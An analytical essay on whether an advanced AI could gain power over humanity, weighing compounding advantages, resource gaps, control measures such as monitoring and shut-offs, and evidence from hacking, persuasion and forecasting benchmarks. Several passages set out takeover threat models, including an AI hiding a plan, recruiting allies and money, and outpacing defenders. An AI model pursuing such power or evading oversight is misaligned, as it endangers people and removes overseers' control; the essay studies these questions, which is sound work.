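Search costs, chaos and the laws of physics limit people as well as machines, and in most fields people are far from those limits. How dangerous an AI is therefore depends mainly on its lead over the people who might oppose it, and much less on how far both are from what physics allows. Two civilisations that could eventually build the same things would still be badly mismatched if one built them a decade earlier. Aaronson made this point about search costs in a passage that Gwern quotes, arguing that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP-hard problems quickly if their imperfect heuristics were better than ours.

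### Do small advantages stay small?

The sceptical argument that Gwern reconstructed depends on more than high search costs. Step 4 is that solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward, and step 5 is that slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

Step 4 is false whenever the reward depends on who comes first. A sprinter who wins by a hundredth of a second still gets the gold medal. A delivery company can survive with routes that are 1% too long, but a rival without that waste has an advantage. If a company earns $100 million a year and spends $97 million, cutting its costs by $1.5 million raises its profit by half.

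Step 5 overlooks how small advantages add up. Gwern gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, whose chess rating peaked at about 2,882, and the program Komodo, which had about 3,358 in 2016. The Elo formula converts the lead of 476 points into an expected score per game:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−476/400)) = 0.94

Ignoring draws, Komodo would win 94% of games. Carlsen would need at least three wins to take a five-game match, and the chance of that is only about 0.2%, so Komodo would win 99.8% of matches. If Carlsen got all his points from draws instead, he would never win a match. (People and programs earn their ratings in separate competitions, so the 476 points are only a rough guide.)

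Small differences also compound over a long plan. If an agent cuts its rate of fatal mistakes from 2% to 1% per step, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 13% to 37%. But it still usually fails, which is a problem for an AI whose plan would collapse the first time someone noticed it.

People would also start with far more money, weapons and factories than a new AI. A simple gambling model shows when skill can make up for that. One player has 10 chips, the other has 1,270, and they play until one of them has everything:

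| Poorer player's chance in each round | Chance of winning everything, one chip per round | Chance of winning everything, staking all 10 chips and then all winnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 51% | 33% | 0.9% |
| 55% | 87% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 98% | 2.8% |

A tiny advantage in skill makes up for much of a huge disadvantage in resources when the stakes are small, but it barely helps when they are large, because the poorer player then has to win seven times in a row. Steps 4 and 5 are therefore roughly right about conflicts decided by a few big confrontations, but wrong about those made up of many small ones. People who suspect that an AI is working against them have good reason to confront it early, while they have most of the resources.

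Speed matters because winning at small stakes takes many rounds. A player who wins 51% of rounds gains one chip every 50 rounds on average, and so needs about 63,500 rounds to win all 1,270 chips. This takes about two months at a thousand rounds a day, but 17 years at ten a day, which is long enough for the other side to learn or change the rules.

An AI can also work in many places at once. Gwern notes that a world-class Go player takes at least 15 years to train, while anyone who has the program AlphaZero can copy it to another computer. A thousand copies of an AI as skilled as one good engineer, each running at 50 times human speed, would do nearly a thousand years of human thinking in a week. But Amodei's limiting factors would leave many of them waiting for results from the outside world.

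Compounding can be very fast, but it stops when the opportunities run out. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander writes that the founder of a forecasting company told him an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. The money doubled about every two weeks. Another seven months at that rate would have produced more than $100 billion, but the founder did not expect to repeat the result. The AI had already made the easy profits, and rivals with similar systems had begun competing for the rest.

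### What would count as magic?

Some people expect a superintelligence to do things we can't imagine. A chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it can't conceive of a ladder, a chainsaw or a helicopter. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025) asks whether people are in the same position relative to a superintelligence, or whether the step from chimp to human was a one-time gain, since people can at least imagine things they can't build, such as starships.

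A few humans already do things that look impossible to the rest of us. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, once recognised Indonesia from a picture of blue sky. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a detailed 19-foot panorama of New York from memory after a 20-minute helicopter flight. Carlsen has played chess against ten people at once without seeing the boards. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, talked armed bank robbers into surrendering over the phone. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán's drug cartel kept operating while he was in prison.

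But most of these abilities bring little power. A camera records a skyline better than Wiltshire can, and a free program plays better chess than Carlsen, but neither has given anyone control of a country. Some of the feats also depended on more than ability. Police often have bank robbers surrounded, which makes it in the robbers' own interest to surrender. Guzmán had suitcases of cash for bribes and a brother outside who ran the business. Rainbolt's best-known video shows only his luckiest guesses.

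The Russian revolutionary Sergei Nechayev is a better example because he had hardly any resources. From solitary confinement in a St Petersburg fortress, he won over enough of his guards to exchange letters with terrorists outside. He never escaped, and he died there.

An AI that had all these abilities, in thousands of copies, would be more formidable than any of these people. But companies and governments already combine the skills of thousands of specialists, which makes them far more powerful than any individual. The AI would have to compete with them or gain control of one.

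Alexander tested OpenAI's model o3 on the same guessing game after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that it had identified a beach from a photo of little more than sand and sky. He used one street-level image from Google and several of his own unpublished photos, with the hidden location data removed:

| Photograph | Where it was | o3's first guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, about 110 miles off |
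| Rocks and an invented flag | A mountain near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Correct, to within 8 km |
| A student's bedroom | California | Ohio |
| A close-up of grass | Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| Brown river water | The Mekong, Thailand | The Ganges, India |
| A house | Michigan | Minnesota |

The guesses about the plain and the rocks unnerved Alexander, but he grew calmer because o3 seemed to rely on clues that people can understand, such as vegetation and the colour of the sky. Readers who tried their own photos also got mixed results. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, one reports that o3 got one photo out of five exactly right and put another on the wrong continent. o3's performance was close to the top of the human range, though it looked like magic to an ordinary person. Willison (2025) describes a five-round match in which o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson,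 a master-level player, on total points, although Patterson made the better guess in three rounds.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that talk of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they point out that modern people differ little biologically from their prehistoric ancestors, but that accumulated knowledge and technology have given them the power to change the planet's climate.

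Gwern, by contrast, uses biology to argue that intelligence can give great power even with diminishing returns. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron seems to add less than the last, yet humans now control the Earth and have driven many other species extinct. Both arguments are partly right. Human brains made it possible to accumulate technology, but doing so took most of the species' history. An AI trained on human writing would not have to start from the beginning.

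Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they think people can stop it from gaining power. A company can give an AI only the access it needs for its task, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install automatic shut-offs. They expect most companies to do this because a badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. The history of self-driving cars partly supports their view. Development took more than two decades, partly because companies could not let the cars learn by crashing, and the cautious Waymo outlasted its more careless rivals, Uber and Cruise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that there are many steps between an increase in capability and its effects on society.

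They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. In their view, chess is a misleading example because programs win it through speed, which few real tasks require. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate a narrow part and people stay in charge of the overall system. In many other tasks, they think people are already close to the "irreducible error", which skill cannot remove because it comes from randomness in the world. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

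Their case is strongest for businesses that introduce AI gradually and can withdraw it if it fails. They leave out military AI, although armies may accept more risk than companies do, and some of the most dangerous uses of AI would be military. Their safeguards also require that people, not the AI, decide what it can access.

A 2026 reply, *ai is not normal technology*, objects that the comparison with people who use AI is true by construction, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. The claim is informative only if the person contributes. Teams of humans and chess programs once beat programs playing alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer helped. The reply adds that AI also overtook people at predicting protein structures, where speed was not the main obstacle.

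People can benefit from an AI that is better than they are at a task if they can check its work, for example by having a computer check a proof. Advice about a negotiation or a war is much harder to check. If people always follow such advice, they have handed the decision to the AI, but they gain little from it if they follow it only when they already agree.

### Could defenders with AI keep up?

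An AI that is far ahead of unaided humans may have no lead over humans who use an equally good AI. The outcome would depend on who has more computers and on whether attack or defence is easier in the field where they compete. The limits on intelligence may not slow both sides equally. A software company can sometimes repair a security flaw within hours, but Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took nearly a year, while the virus could spread without trials, factories or regulatory approval. Practical limits can therefore make a dangerous AI more dangerous if they slow the defence but not the attack.

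Resources can also outweigh skill. Specially trained versions of the program Leela Chess Zero can start without a knight and still beat grandmasters in fast games. But no program with only a king and pawns could reliably beat a competent player with a full set of pieces. An AI confined to a few closely guarded servers might be at a similar disadvantage, while one that already managed thousands of companies would not.

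In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can predict who will win a contest without predicting how. Someone playing a top chess program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. They compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not have guessed from the sight of Spanish ships that the strangers had guns. They think an AI with internet access could find money and people to work for it, so its lack of a body or an army would not stop it. They also argue that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI share its makers' goals, so the defenders' AI might not defend them.

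The chess comparison is convincing if the AI starts with comparable resources and people can't leave the game. It is weaker while people can still switch the AI off. Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies against the Aztecs, and smallpox killed a large part of their population, so guns alone did not defeat them. An AI could recruit allies too, and the Kalshi story suggests that money might not be its hardest problem. The objection about the defenders' AI is harder to answer, because most plans for matching a dangerous AI depend on having another AI that people can trust.

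### How large is the lead in practice?

AI's lead over people is largest in games, where the rules are exact and a program can practise millions of times. It is smaller, and harder to measure, in the skills that would matter most for gaining power.

Hacking is like the chip game with small stakes, because attackers can try thousands of times and a failed attempt often does them little harm. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80–90% of the work, much faster than people could have, but only a few of the attacks succeeded, and its results sometimes included passwords that did not work. Defenders can use the same abilities. In an August 2025 contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 70 flaws planted in real software and repaired 43 of them.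 But many system owners take months to install repairs. Attackers also still cannot break some defences, such as the 2,048-bit RSA keys in common use.

AI has been more persuasive than ordinary people, but not clearly more persuasive than experts. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political views, it was more persuasive in 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people to persuade quiz takers to choose particular answers. These persuaders succeeded 60% of the time, while an AI model succeeded 68% of the time. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so accepting bad advice went slightly against their interests.

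Neither experiment refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the human persuaders had no special training and the stakes were small. *ai is not normal technology* says the prediction is already on its way to being false, and mentions suicides linked to chatbots. Those deaths show that chatbots can seriously harm vulnerable people, but not whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a skilled human manipulator.

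Forecasting is the best test because events eventually show who was right. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar sites. An earlier projection by the institute, cited in *ai is not normal technology*, had put parity in mid-2027.

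*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores date from 2024, so the AI systems were competing against an old record. The institute admits that its adjustment for this grows less reliable over time. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each market question. By 11 August none of its 527 entrants had clearly beaten that price, so a forecaster can score well just by staying close to it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than market prices, but combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone, so the system had picked up something that traders had missed.

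The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by having professionals and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the leading bots, combined as a team, against a team of professionals. Zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
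| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to show that the professionals were really better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot leading it on 20 August, with a human second. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots.

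An AI that only matches the best humans can still have a large advantage if it is much cheaper. Alexander used a forecasting AI to estimate the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, at a cost of $8. Another company's AI estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so few people would do it.

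An agent that wants power has to know what would happen if it acted, not just what will happen anyway. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and that experts still thought them weaker than top superforecasters. The best forecasters, human and AI, have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI's agents then solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations.

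Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since AI has matched the best human forecasters without clearly passing them. But the bots were well behind as recently as mid-2025, and an improving system will match people at some point even if it later goes far beyond them. Alexander generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but considers this a fair test of their view. If the scores level off near the best human results, there may be something special about the human level, and AI might stall there in persuasion and research too. If the scores keep rising, we should expect AI to pass the human level in other skills as well. In July 2026 he thought the answer would be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.
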